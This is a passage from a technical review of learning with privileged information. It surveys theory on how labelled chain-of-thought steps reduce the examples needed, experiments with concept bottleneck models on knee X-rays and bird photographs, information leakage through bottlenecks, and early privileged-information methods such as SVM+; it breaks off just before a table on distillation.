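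The guarantee requires each step to depend on only a few earlier results, because the amount of training needed grows exponentially with that number. One can break any polynomial-time computation into steps of this kind, so the network can learn any such computation if enough of its steps have labels. Wies and colleagues also show, under assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, that no polynomial-time learner can learn some of these tasks without step labels. They cite an experiment with a similar pattern, in which language models got over 99% of eight-digit additions right when trained with intermediate calculations and about 35% when trained without them.

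Parity also shows why statistical savings (fewer examples) should be considered separately from computational savings (less calculation). Any two different parity rules agree on half of all inputs, so each example eliminates about half of the wrong candidates. In the 64-bit case, 66 examples with only the answers labeled are enough to identify the right rule with a probability of about 97%. With labels for the pairs, about 20 examples are enough. The labels cut the number of examples by a factor of about three, but they cut the number of candidates a simple search has to consider by a factor of nearly 10¹⁵. The computational saving depends on the method, because if the answers contain no mistakes, a program can treat them as linear equations and find the rule quickly without step labels.

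### How much the steps reveal

*CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) measures how much labelling the steps in a chain of thought (CoT) reduces the number of examples a learner needs. Let d measure the size of the set of rules the learner chooses from; for a finite set, d is the logarithm of the number of rules. If a rule gives the wrong answer on a fraction ε of inputs, only about one example in 1/ε reveals the error, so learning from answers alone takes a number of examples proportional to d/ε. With labelled steps, the learner can also reject a rule that reaches the right answer through the wrong steps.

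For two rules h₁ and h₂, the CoT information is

I(h₁, h₂) = −log P(h₁ and h₂ give the same steps and the same answer),

where P is the probability over random inputs. For a whole set of rules, I(ε) is the smallest CoT information between the true rule and any rule whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. Such a rule matches one random labelled example with a probability of at most e^(−I(ε)), and it matches all of m examples with a probability of at most e^(−m·I(ε)). The number of examples needed is therefore proportional to d/I(ε).

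Two rules for leap years illustrate the difference. Under the Gregorian rule, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 and not by 400. Under the older Julian rule, every year divisible by 4 is a leap year. The two rules give different answers in only three years out of 400, or 0.75%, but their steps differ in 25% of years. When a year is divisible by 4, the Gregorian rule requires checking whether it is also divisible by 100, and the Julian rule requires no further check.

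Suppose the Gregorian rule is true. If the examples show only answers, the Julian rule fits m random examples with probability 0.9925^m, which falls below 5% after 398 examples. If the examples also show the steps, the probability is 0.75^m, and 11 examples are enough. The CoT information is −log 0.75, or about 0.29, compared with 0.0075 for answers alone, a 38-fold difference.

How much the steps help depends on how they relate to the answer. If the two are unrelated, the steps do not reduce the number of examples needed, and if every chain spells out the whole rule, one example is enough. Altabaa and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of examples needed. With fewer than log(1/δ)/I(ε) examples, there is a probability of at least δ that some rule with an error of ε or more fits all the data. No learning method can avoid this limit, because both such a rule and the true one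 fit the data.

They tested the theory on finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move between a few states. The answer is whether the machine ends in a particular state, and the steps are the states it passes through. Based on the CoT information, they predicted that for strings of ten symbols, learning without any error would take about 600 times fewer examples with the steps than without them. In the simulations, it took between 100 and 1,000 times fewer. The predicted gain rose with the length of the strings, because a longer string takes the machine through more of its possible moves between states. A learner that saw only the first few states of each sequence still got most of the benefit.

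A second simulation showed a much smaller gain, roughly fivefold, where the theory predicted sixfold. Its rules compute each new bit from a weighted sum of the previous eight, and the answer is the sixteenth new bit. Each example with steps has 16 labelled bits instead of one, so the learner needed about a fifth of the examples but about three times as many labels. For the automata, a 600-fold gain at ten states per example would still mean 60 times fewer labels.

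### Longer chains

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model for studying how the number of examples needed for learning depends on the number of steps, T. In this model, a single rule produces each token, a small unit of text, from all the text before it. Applying the rule T times produces a chain of tokens, and the last token is the answer. The paper proves that the number of examples needed grows no faster than log T when every step is labelled, and no faster than T when only the answer is.

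Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran showed in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) that when the steps are labelled, the number of training examples needed doesn't have to grow with the number of steps, T, provided that the rules for a single step have a finite VC dimension. A longer chain gives the learner more chances to make an error, but also more labelled steps to learn from. When only the final answers are labelled, the number of examples can grow at nearly any rate from constant to linear in T, depending on the set of rules. For a task that takes 1,000 steps, step labels could therefore reduce the number of examples by almost nothing or by a factor of about 1,000.

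The construction for the linear case uses a rule based on a hidden, infinite string of bits. If the text so far matches the beginning of this string, the rule outputs the string's next bit; otherwise it outputs 0. A single step is easy to learn because these rules have a VC dimension of 1. But when a prompt matches the beginning of the hidden string, the answer after T steps reveals only the bit T places past the end of the prompt, while a labelled chain reveals all T bits.

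The first proof that the number of examples needed doesn't depend on chain length gave a bound that can grow exponentially with the VC dimension. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) removes this exponential factor by training several predictors on random resamples of the data and having them vote on each token. When there are only two possible tokens, this method needs no more examples, up to a constant factor, than learning to predict a single token. A single predictor has to be right at every step, which for some sets of rules can increase the number of examples needed by a factor of log T, where T is the chain length. Voting works as long as most predictors are right at each step, even if each one makes a mistake somewhere in the chain. For 95% confidence, the method needs 16 predictors for chains of 1,000 steps and 26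 for chains of a million.

### Limits on the saving

In all these models, the same input always leads to the same chain. Language models instead choose each token at random from a set of probabilities. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, study this case for chains of M tokens and measure error by how far the predicted probabilities for the last token are from the true ones. If n labelled chains are enough to bring the error down to ε/24, then at most

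(40M/ε) × (1 + n)

examples with answers only are enough for an error of ε. Steps can therefore save a great deal, but they cannot make a task learnable if no amount of answers would. The cap is loose in practice: with M = 100, ε = 0.1 and n = 20, it is 840,000 examples.

This bound is a poor guide to how much computation learning requires, because its proof uses a procedure that no computer could carry out. The learner takes n inputs without steps, fills in the missing tokens in every possible way, and trains one model on each version. One of the versions must be correct. The learner then uses further answers to combine the models' predictions into one that is nearly as good as the best of them. With n = 20 and M = 100, there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ versions.

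The comparison also depends on the stricter error target for the labelled chains. Doron-Arad and colleagues construct tasks where, at equal accuracy, labelling the steps saves more than any chosen multiple of M/ε. They tailor these tasks to the accuracy level and do not suggest that natural tasks behave this way.

A more natural case is a rule that computes each token's probability from a weighted sum of the last d tokens. With chains of d² tokens, learning takes about d/ε examples if every step is labelled, or about d²/ε if only the final answer is, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 100, labelling the steps reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 100, but each chain contains 10,000 tokens, so the total number of labels rises by a factor of about 100. The extra labels hardly matter if software records the steps, but they would matter a lot if people had to write them.

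A learner may not need a label for every step. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses which steps to ask about. It learns short stretches of the computation first and then joins them into longer ones. The number of labels it needs grows more slowly than any power of T, whereas labelling every step takes at least T labels. The proof covers only computations like those of the finite automata, where the current state contains everything that matters for the next step.

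Researchers also dispute how to reward a model that already writes out its steps. Process supervision rewards each step, while outcome supervision gives a single reward for the whole attempt. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that outcome supervision needs no more data than process supervision, apart from factors that are polynomial in the number of steps, H. This fits the success of reasoning models trained without human demonstrations. It is also compatible with the results on labelled chains, because both learners in the paper see all the steps. In the knee example, outcome supervision would be like giving a single score to a student's whole report, including the findings, which is different from showing the student only grades.

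To recover the missing rewards, the learner looks for step rewards that add up to the known totals. An overestimate at one step could cancel an underestimate at another, so the total could be right even though both steps are wrong. But if many different attempts pass through the same state, the total error before that state would have to cancel the total error after it for every combination of beginning and ending, which is possible only if each of these two totals is nearly the same in every attempt.

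Two conditions limit how far this result applies to language models. First, the error in the estimated value of a strategy is at most a multiple of H^1.5/√n for n attempts, so the guarantee may require H³ times as much data, or 1,000 times as much for ten steps. Second, attempts have to share states. If the state is all the text so far, as it is for a language model writing one token at a time, two attempts never reach the same state again after they diverge. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their result then loses its main advantage. The data would have to cover whole attempts, and the amount needed can grow exponentially with H.

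### What the computational claims assume

The statistical results don't depend on any unproven assumption about what computers can do quickly, unlike most claims that learning from answers takes too long.

| Claim about learning from answers only | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient-based training cannot learn parity efficiently (Wies and colleagues) | Nothing unproven, but it covers only training on averaged gradients of limited precision |
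| Some tasks with easy steps defeat every polynomial-time learner (Wies and colleagues) | Either standard cryptography is secure, or no polynomial-time method can show that random logic formulas have no solution |
| No polynomial-time method can learn the weighted-sum rule for tokens (Doron-Arad and colleagues) | Learning parity with noise is hard |

Learning parity with noise is the parity task with some of the answers flipped at random, so the equation-solving method no longer works. Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that their weighted-sum rule can be learned in polynomial time when the intermediate steps are labelled.

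The unproven assumptions in the table all concern polynomial time. None of them depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger assumption that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Learning parity with noise, for instance, is assumed to be hard even though an algorithm that solves it in less than exponential time has been known since 2000. All these assumptions would fail if P equalled NP, meaning that whenever computers can check a problem's solutions in polynomial time, they can also solve the problem in polynomial time. Whether P equals NP is an open question.

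### Steps that the learner can reproduce

The proofs that step labels help assume that the labels come from a correct procedure that the learner can represent. Under this assumption, I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so in principle the steps can only help. Altabaa and colleagues (2025) also show how labels can do harm when the assumption fails. In their example, one of the available rules gives all the right answers, but no rule can reproduce any of the labelled chains. Training on the chains therefore cannot distinguish the good rule from the others, although training on the answers alone would find it.

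Human solutions can violate the assumption. People skip steps, make mistakes that cancel out, and explain an answer after reaching it another way. If two annotators solve the same problem by different correct methods, the models in which each input has one chain no longer apply. The model of Doron-Arad and colleagues allows for such variation, but the learner must still be able to represent the probability of each step. Training the learner to copy the annotators' steps would also push it away from any better procedure it could have found.

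Knee grading only partly meets these conditions. The step from the findings to the grade is short, and radiologists actually use it. The step from the image to a finding such as a bone spur is a long visual computation with no labels for its intermediate steps. In the analysis by Wies and colleagues, it would count as a single step that depends on thousands of pixels, and the upper bound on the training required grows exponentially with that number. The network still has to learn this part end to end, with the findings as its target instead of the grade.

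## Experiments with concept labels in image classification

The knee X-rays are close to the theory's ideal case because a few findings nearly determine the grade. Koh and colleagues also tested the same kinds of model on bird photographs, where the concept labels relate differently to the answer. Concept labels improved accuracy on both datasets, but a strict bottleneck helped only on the X-rays.

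### Knee X-rays and bird photographs

The knee dataset has 36,369 X-rays, each showing one knee at one of five visits. No patient appears in both the training and the test data. Koh and colleagues merged the two lowest grades because the findings could rarely distinguish them, which left a scale from 0 to 3. They measured error as the root mean squared difference between predicted and true grades.

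The bird dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with about 30 training photographs per species. Crowdworkers who weren't bird experts marked each photograph for 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species had. The error here is the share of photographs a model assigns to the wrong species.

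| Model | Knee error (grade points) | Bird error (share wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 0.175 |
| Multitask | 0.425 | 0.162 |

On the X-rays, the sequential and joint bottlenecks had about 5% less error than the end-to-end model. The independent bottleneck's advantage is unclear because its error varied by ±0.024 between training runs. Multitask training, which uses no bottleneck, gave about 70% of the largest improvement.

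On the bird dataset, the independent and sequential bottlenecks did much worse than the end-to-end model, and the multitask model did best. Concept labels therefore reduced error on both datasets when the model didn't have to base its answer on the concepts. In the linear theory, unrestricted multitask training doesn't reduce error, but in a deep network the labels also shape the layers that the answer uses. However, the multitask models had one more setting to tune, the weight on the concept labels, which gave them more chances to find a good configuration.

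Koh and colleagues retrained the models on random fractions of the data. On the X-rays, the sequential bottleneck trained on about 25% of the images matched the end-to-end model trained on all of them. On the birds, the joint bottleneck and the end-to-end model were more accurate than the other two bottlenecks at every dataset size. The joint bottleneck was slightly ahead of the end-to-end model when data were scarce and behind it on the full dataset, a crossover that the linear theory predicts.

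The 25% figure can make the bottleneck's advantage look larger than it is. The two models' errors on the full dataset differ by only 5%, and if error falls slowly as images are added, even a small difference in error corresponds to a large difference in the number of images. The training set also has almost nine X-rays per patient. If Koh and colleagues sampled X-rays rather than patients, as their description suggests, a random quarter of the images would still include about nine in ten patients. In that case, the bottleneck needed far fewer images but almost as many patients, and recruiting patients may be the expensive part.

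Koh and colleagues chose the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, on the full dataset and reused them for every fraction. This doesn't inflate the 25% figure, because the end-to-end model had settings chosen for the amount of data it used, while the bottleneck trained on a quarter of the images did not. Comparisons between models trained on the same small fraction of the data are less reliable, since an end-to-end model might have done better with other settings.

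### What the labels add in each dataset

Each knee finding describes an individual image. Two knees with the same grade can have bone spurs in different places, so the findings contain information that the grade leaves out. Radiologists also use the findings to assign the grade, so that information is relevant.

The bird labels contain no such information. After the majority vote, every photograph of a species has the same 112 attribute values, so anyone who knows the species can look them up. The attributes also determine the species. In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, Opsahl and Antun (2024) gave a simple classifier the true attributes and no image, and it identified the species with 100% accuracy.

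The bird labels can add information about how species resemble each other. A network has about 30 photographs to learn each species from, but at least 300 to learn an attribute that ten or more species share. This could explain why the joint bottleneck had a small advantage when photographs were scarce.

Labels of this kind can also take little work to produce. The table of 200 species and 112 attributes has 22,400 entries, or about four per training photograph, and an ornithologist could fill it in without looking at the photographs. By comparison, the crowdworkers made 312 judgements for each photograph.

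However, a species-level label can be wrong for a particular photograph. A bird facing the camera still has a label for the colour of its back, which isn't visible. A network can predict that colour only by identifying the species, so part of the "bottleneck" may go from image to species to attributes and back to species.

In the knee data, radiologists scored most of the findings only in patients who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some point, so a recorded bone spur also shows that the patient reached that grade, perhaps in the other knee or in a later year. Some of the gain may come from this extra information about grades rather than from the findings themselves.

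Koh and colleagues also tested whether the end-to-end model had learned the findings without labels for them. They fitted linear probes, which are simple models that predict a property from a network's internal values. The best probe predicted the findings with an average error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottlenecks (in units of each finding's standard deviation). So even with all the training images, the end-to-end model had not learned the findings in a form from which a linear probe could predict them as accurately as the bottlenecks did. It may still have represented them in a more complicated form.

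### Changing the background

Concept labels can also affect which features a network relies on. To test this, Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species always appeared against its own type of background, such as a forest path. In the test images, they shuffled these backgrounds among the species.

The end-to-end model misidentified 62.7% of the test birds. The joint and independent bottlenecks misidentified 48.2%, and the sequential bottleneck 49.6%. The species-level attribute labels helped here because several species share each attribute, so a network learning "black wings" is trained on examples with many different backgrounds. A network that learns only species names can rely on the background, because it perfectly predicts the species in the training images.

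More photographs of the same kind would not have corrected the end-to-end model, because the background would still have predicted the species in each one. This is the opposite of ontology bias, because here the model without human concepts has an error that more data won't remove. However, the test is deliberately extreme, and the bottleneck models still got almost half of the birds wrong. Koh and colleagues also caution that an arbitrary set of concepts might not make a model more robust. If nearly all the birds with a certain attribute had appeared against water, a model could have learned to detect the water instead of the attribute.

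### Bottlenecks with a side channel

Opsahl and Antun wanted to use concept labels to improve accuracy and were willing to give up interpretability. They built three hybrid models. Two are bottlenecks with a side channel that carries other image features to the final layer. The third predicts the concepts at successive layers and passes all of these predictions and the last hidden layer's output to the final layer.

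Unlike Koh and colleagues, they tuned hyperparameters separately for each model and each amount of data. On six subsets of the bird data, the hybrid models were generally more accurate than both the end-to-end network and the strict bottleneck. Two of the three hybrids were about the same size as the end-to-end network, but the third had about two and a half times as many trainable parameters.

Correct attributes probably did not produce the gain on birds. In Opsahl and Antun's experiment, about half of the test photographs had 15 or more wrong attribute predictions out of 112. Opsahl and Antun consider this about as good as random guessing, because most attributes are absent from any one bird. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models made only about four mistakes per photograph, likely because Koh and colleagues adjusted the whole pretrained image network, while Opsahl and Antun kept it fixed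 and trained only the layers on top.

For a cleaner test, Opsahl and Antun created ConceptShapes, a family of artificial datasets. Each image shows two shapes, and the task is to name the combination, such as a triangle and a rectangle. The concepts are visible properties like shape colour, outline thickness and background stripes. A setting *s* controls how closely the concepts relate to the class. Each class has some concepts that appear with probability *s* and others with probability 1 − *s*. At *s* = 0.5 the concepts are irrelevant, and at *s* = 1 they are the same in every image of a class.

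The hybrid models generally did best with nine concepts, *s* = 0.98 and between 50 and 250 images per class, and this time they predicted the concepts well. When Opsahl and Antun used five concepts, which contained less information about the class, the hybrids' advantage shrank. At *s* = 0.5, the hybrids did no worse than the ordinary network. The side channel therefore kept useless concepts from hurting the hybrids' performance, and the labels helped more when they were more closely related to the class.

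All the models improved as *s* rose, including the network without concept labels, because colours and stripes became clues that any model could use. The labels helped models find those clues from few images. The datasets are unusually favourable to concept labels, since people's natural descriptions of a photograph rarely match the clues to the answer so closely.

### Scarce labels

Developers could save money by labelling concepts in only some of the training images. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* tests partial labelling on the bird data by removing most of the attribute labels while keeping every species label. Each accuracy below comes from a single training run.

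| Model | All concept labels | 20% of labels | 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 65.3% | 24.1% | 10.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 68.8% | 60.7% | 59.4% |
| Bottleneck with grouped features | 68.7% | 63.7% | 63.5% |

A concept embedding model represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single value. The model in the last row is an ordinary bottleneck with an extra training term. This term sorts the image network's features into groups and encourages similar activity within each group, to keep the evidence for each concept separate.

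The last two models kept most of their accuracy with a tenth of the labels, but this doesn't show that they learned the concepts from fewer labels. According to Koh and colleagues, about one attribute in ten is present on average, so a model that always predicted "absent" would be right about 90% of the time. With 10% of the labels, the grouped model's attribute predictions were 88.3% accurate. The grouped model may have identified the species largely through information other than the attributes. The experiment also has no end-to-end baseline. Such a model uses no attribute labels, so its accuracy would have been the same in all three columns.

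### Noisy labels

Wrong concept labels can be worse than missing ones. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped a random share of the attribute labels from present to absent or the reverse, then trained independent bottlenecks on the altered labels. On the bird dataset, accuracy fell from 74.3% with clean labels to 50.4% with 20% of the labels flipped and 4.0% with 40% flipped. On a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, it fell from 86.5% to 82.3% and 41.9% at the same levels of flipping. When Park and colleagues corrupted the attributes and the final answers separately, errors in the attributes alone lowered accuracy almost as much as errors in both.

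Rare attributes help explain why 20% noise is so harmful. Suppose an attribute appears in 100 of 1,000 photographs. Flipping 20% of the labels leaves 80 correct "present" labels and adds 180 false ones, so more than two-thirds of the photographs labelled "present" don't show the attribute. With 40% noise, 86% of the "present" labels are false.

In an analysis of the bird data, about 23% of the attributes lost more accuracy than average when labels were flipped. With 40% of the labels flipped, predictions for these attributes were right less than 40% of the time, while predictions for the others were right more than 98% of the time. For 189 of the 200 species, the five attributes with the most influence on the answer were all among the vulnerable 23%.

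Other concept models also lost accuracy as the noise increased, but their predictions for vulnerable attributes stayed more accurate. With 40% noise, a concept embedding model and two models that account for how attributes occur together got these attributes right between 54% and 56% of the time, compared with just under 40% for the ordinary bottleneck. Park and colleagues trained these models with different networks and settings, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the design.

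Random flips are also easy to remove from species-level labels. If each of 30 photographs has a 20% chance of a wrong label, a majority vote is wrong less than once in 4,000 cases. Voting doesn't help when most annotators make the same mistake, and it can't be used for knee X-rays, where each image needs its own labels. The results are therefore most relevant to findings that a single reader scores.

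Training can also make correct labels wrong. Developers often crop images at random to add variety, and a crop can remove the beak while leaving the label for its colour. In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that wrong concept labels reduced performance by 25% in some cases. Their remedy treats each label as probably better than the model's own guess, without assuming that it is correct. This makes the training updates more conservative, and it improved results on three real datasets with and without added noise.

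### How information leaks through a bottleneck

A bottleneck passes on numbers, and a number can hold more than a yes or no. Suppose two species share every labelled attribute, including black wings. A strict bottleneck that passed on only "present" or "absent" could do no better than guess between them. Joint training can get around this limit in a few steps:

1. The bottleneck at first gives both species the same score for black wings, and the final layer gives each species a probability of 50%.
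2. The error in the answer sends a correction back through the bottleneck into the image network. The correction favours any change that separates the two species.
3. The image network starts to score black wings at 0.97 for one species and 0.91 for the other, using a difference in the image that no label describes.
4. The final layer learns to treat 0.97 and 0.91 as signs of different species.

Scores of 0.91 and 0.97 both count as "present", so the measured concept accuracy doesn't change. With the usual logarithmic loss, the penalty for giving 0.91 instead of 0.97 is about 0.064. Koh and colleagues multiplied concept losses by 0.01 in their joint bird model, which reduces the penalty to about 0.0006. Telling the two species apart can reduce the loss on the answer by up to 0.69, about a thousand times as much.

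This is probably part of why joint training closed about two-thirds of the gap between the sequential bottleneck and the end-to-end model on the birds. Some of the improvement may be legitimate, since the joint model also predicted the attributes slightly more accurately. But its final layer received raw scores, which can take any value. When Koh and colleagues converted the scores to probabilities between 0 and 1, the error rose from 0.199 to 0.224. They suspected that the conversion made training harder, though it also limits how much extra information the scores can carry.

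A clearer sign of leakage came from the X-rays. Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with very little weight on predicting the findings. When they replaced its predicted findings with the radiologists' own, the error in the grade rose slightly. Correct findings should help a model that uses them as findings, so this model must have been using its predicted values for something else.

Opsahl and Antun found two further signs. When they rounded the concept predictions to yes or no, the ordinary bottleneck lost a substantial amount of accuracy on the birds, while the hybrids' accuracy changed little because they had a side channel. They also made tiny changes to bird photographs, and for 57.4% of the photographs the bottleneck model chose a different species even though all 112 yes-or-no predictions stayed the same.

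### Measuring leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) measures leakage with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The method compares what the predicted value of a concept reveals about the answer with what the true value reveals:

leakage score = (information about the answer in the predicted concept − information about the answer in the true concept) / total uncertainty about the answer

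Negative results count as zero because they indicate a poorly learned concept rather than leakage. A model's score is the average over its concepts.

For example, suppose the answer is "yes" when at least one of two concepts is present, and the concepts are independent and each present half the time. The uncertainty about the answer is 0.81 bits. Knowing the true value of the first concept removes 0.31 bits, or 38%. If the model's predicted value for that concept matched the answer exactly, it would remove 100%, and the leakage score would be 0.62. When Parisini and colleagues trained a model on a task of this kind with little weight on the concepts, the predicted values for the first concept came to resemble the answer more than the concept.

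A second score measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true concepts do. This leakage between concepts can help a model, because information about one concept can make up for errors in another. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) nevertheless argues that it is always undesirable, since it spoils the concepts' meaning. The paper objects less to extra information about the answer, which can be useful if the concept set is incomplete and the designer controls the leakage.

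Parisini and colleagues checked their leakage scores by comparing models that did equally well on ordinary measures. On a dataset of simple three-dimensional shapes, two models got nearly every concept and every answer right. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model did as well as a final stage trained directly on true concepts, while the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower. The leakage scores, unlike concept accuracy, identified the second model as leakier.

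Across eight datasets, the correlation between the main leakage score and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The scores were close to zero, as they should be, for independently trained bottlenecks that pass on only yes-or-no values. Because the scores are calculated from single concepts or pairs of concepts, they could miss information spread thinly over many concepts.

Parisini and colleagues identify four main causes of leakage: concept values that can hold too much information, missing concepts, a final stage that cannot compute the answer from the concepts, and too little weight on the concept labels. Concept embedding models leak by design, because they represent each concept as a list of numbers, which can hold much more information than the concept itself. This leakage may be why such a model did well when labels were scarce.

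### What a real bottleneck costs

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from these models' ordinary training objective. It requires each value in the bottleneck to predict its concept, but doesn't stop the value from containing other information. A value could even encode the whole image and still meet the requirement.

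Their alternative adds a penalty when a bottleneck value differs from what the concept label alone would predict. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if it is present and −3 if absent. The model also adds random noise to each value, which hides small differences like the one between 0.97 and 0.91. A stronger penalty makes the bottleneck stricter.

Almudévar and colleagues tested the models with deliberately incomplete concept sets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

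| Dataset | Labelled concepts | End-to-end | Ordinary bottleneck | Strictest bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (object shapes) | Other properties of the scene | 100.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (object shapes) | Other properties of the scene | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday images) | 64 of 143 attributes | 72.1 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 12 of 27 attribute groups | 77.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
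| Animals | 20 of 85 attributes | 91.6 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

In the first two rows, the concepts contain little information about the answer. An ordinary bottleneck still answered almost every question correctly, so nearly all the information it needed must have come through leakage. All the models predicted the concepts perfectly on these two datasets.

Strict bottlenecks lost much less accuracy on the last three datasets, between about 2 and 4 percentage points compared with the end-to-end model. Incomplete concept sets can therefore be good enough when the missing concepts overlap with the labelled ones. For instance, an animal's other attributes may make it clear that it has hooves. But the loss depends on how much is missing. In the experiment by Marcou and colleagues, the accuracy of a strict bottleneck with only nine animal attributes fell to 68%.

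The CIFAR-10 figure probably understates the downside of a strict bottleneck, because the strictest setting there still leaked nearly as much information as the ordinary bottleneck. Almudévar and colleagues measured how much the bottleneck revealed about the unlabelled attributes, beyond what the labelled ones did. The strictest setting reduced this from 28.1% of the uncertainty to zero on MPI3D, but only from 18.5% to 17.6% on CIFAR-10.

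Leakage also occurs when it brings no benefit. On MPI3D, ordinary bottlenecks kept some information about an object's vertical position, which was irrelevant to the answer. A sequential bottleneck might therefore leak too. Its image network isn't trained on the answer, but its concept scores can contain other information by accident, which the final stage can learn to use.

### What leakage means for the two claims

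Leakage weakens much of the evidence that human concepts are sufficient. A bottleneck that matches an end-to-end model may have a good set of concepts, or it may be passing other information through them. In the MPI3D experiment, leakage hid severe ontology bias, so anyone who checked only concept accuracy and answer accuracy would have concluded that a nearly useless set of concepts was complete.

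Leakage has less effect on the claim that labels speed learning, because the labels may still guide the image network towards useful features, much as in multitask training, even if the final stage also uses other information. It undermines the stronger claim that a model can learn faster while basing its answers only on human concepts.

For the X-rays, the independent bottleneck is the best check on that stronger claim, because its final stage learns from the radiologists' true findings and so cannot learn to use accidental information in the predicted ones. On the full dataset, its error was 0.435, about the same as the end-to-end model's 0.441. This is good evidence that relying on the ten findings reduces knee-grading accuracy little, if at all. But the 25% result comes from the sequential bottleneck, whose final stage learns from predicted findings and could use accidental information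 in them.

A fair test of both claims would compare bottlenecks that don't leak with end-to-end models at many data sizes. Rounding the bottleneck's values to yes or no doesn't always prevent leaks. Even 112 yes-or-no values have far more combinations than there are bird species, so a jointly trained model can encode the species in a pattern of wrong attributes. Training the two stages independently prevents this.

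### Right answers from wrong concepts

A model can also learn the wrong concepts when no extra information passes through the bottleneck. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies systems in which a neural network finds concepts in an image and a fixed logical rule computes the answer from them. These systems usually learn from answers alone. A reasoning shortcut occurs when the network learns concepts with the wrong meaning that still produce the right answers.

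The main example is a self-driving car that must stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is in the road. A network can classify every pedestrian as a red light and still make the right decision every time. If developers then reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, it won't stop for pedestrians either.

Marconato and colleagues prove a formula for counting the possible shortcuts. A simplified version of this example, with only the two concepts, has four situations: a clear road, a red light, a pedestrian, or both. The car may go only if the road is clear, so the network has to recognise that situation correctly. It can describe each of the other three situations as any of those three, because the car stops in all of them. The formula therefore gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every answer right, and only one of them has the intended concepts.

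Concept labels can rule out the other 26 possibilities, whereas more examples with answers cannot, because all 26 fit every possible example. Labelling the concepts in one of the three "stop" situations leaves nine possibilities, labelling two leaves three, and labelling all three leaves only the intended one. This calculation assumes the network treats all images of a situation alike, so a real network would need many labelled images of each.

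Training on a second task can also help. If the network must give the right answers under the ambulance's rule as well, only four of the 27 possibilities remain. The network then has to distinguish a red light without a pedestrian from a pedestrian, but it can still be wrong about whether the light is red when a pedestrian is present.

In this example, concept labels help when developers reuse the concepts for a new task or when a person relies on them to understand a decision. They don't make the car learn its original task any faster, because the shortcuts already give perfect answers. An experiment that measures only accuracy on the original task would therefore not show this benefit.

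## Experiments that test whether privileged information itself causes the gain

Adding concept labels to training usually changes other things too. The model may get an extra layer or more random noise, and researchers may tune it more carefully or train it for longer. Any of these can raise accuracy, so a better score doesn't prove that the labels helped. The most direct tests of whether the labels cause the gain come from research on privileged information in general, much of which uses information other than concepts.

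### Attributes, bounding boxes and text

In *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*, Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014) tested SVM+ and their own method, Margin Transfer, on image recognition. Both methods use privileged information to estimate how hard each training example is. Margin Transfer first trains a support vector machine on the privileged information alone and records how far each example falls on the correct side of the boundary. It then trains a second machine on the images, using that recorded distance as the target instead of the usual distance of 1. If the first machine misclassified an example, the target is only 0.1, so the example has little influence.

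One experiment trained classifiers to distinguish two kinds of animal using 100 images of each, with 85 attributes such as colour and body parts as privileged information. Margin Transfer beat an ordinary support vector machine on 32 of 45 pairs of animals, and SVM+ beat it on 27. The gains were small, averaging about 0.35 percentage points for Margin Transfer and less than 0.1 for SVM+ over all 45 pairs. The attribute values were estimates from an existing image model, not human labels for these images, so some of the gain may have come from that model's training data.

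Bounding boxes, which mark where an object is in an image, worked better with SVM+. SVM+ beat an ordinary SVM on 14 of 17 kinds of snake and five of six kinds of ball. The largest gain was on rugby balls, where accuracy rose from 76.1% to 82.9%. A classifier that saw only the boxed region got 71.1% of the rugby-ball images right, which is below the ordinary SVM's score, so the gain didn't come from learning from a more accurate classifier.

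Using shop descriptions of products as privileged information brought no improvement, even though classifiers that read the descriptions sorted the products with at least 96% accuracy, compared with 82% to 93% for classifiers that saw the images. Sharmanska and colleagues point out that the correct answers would be perfectly accurate privileged information but would teach the model nothing new.

They also asked crowdworkers to rank animal images from easiest to hardest and used the rankings in place of the attributes. Training with the rankings beat the ordinary machine on 18 of 28 pairs, but never by more than about 0.8 points.

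### Distillation and dropout

Lopez-Paz and colleagues tested distillation in four simulations, each with 200 training examples of 50 input numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new examples.

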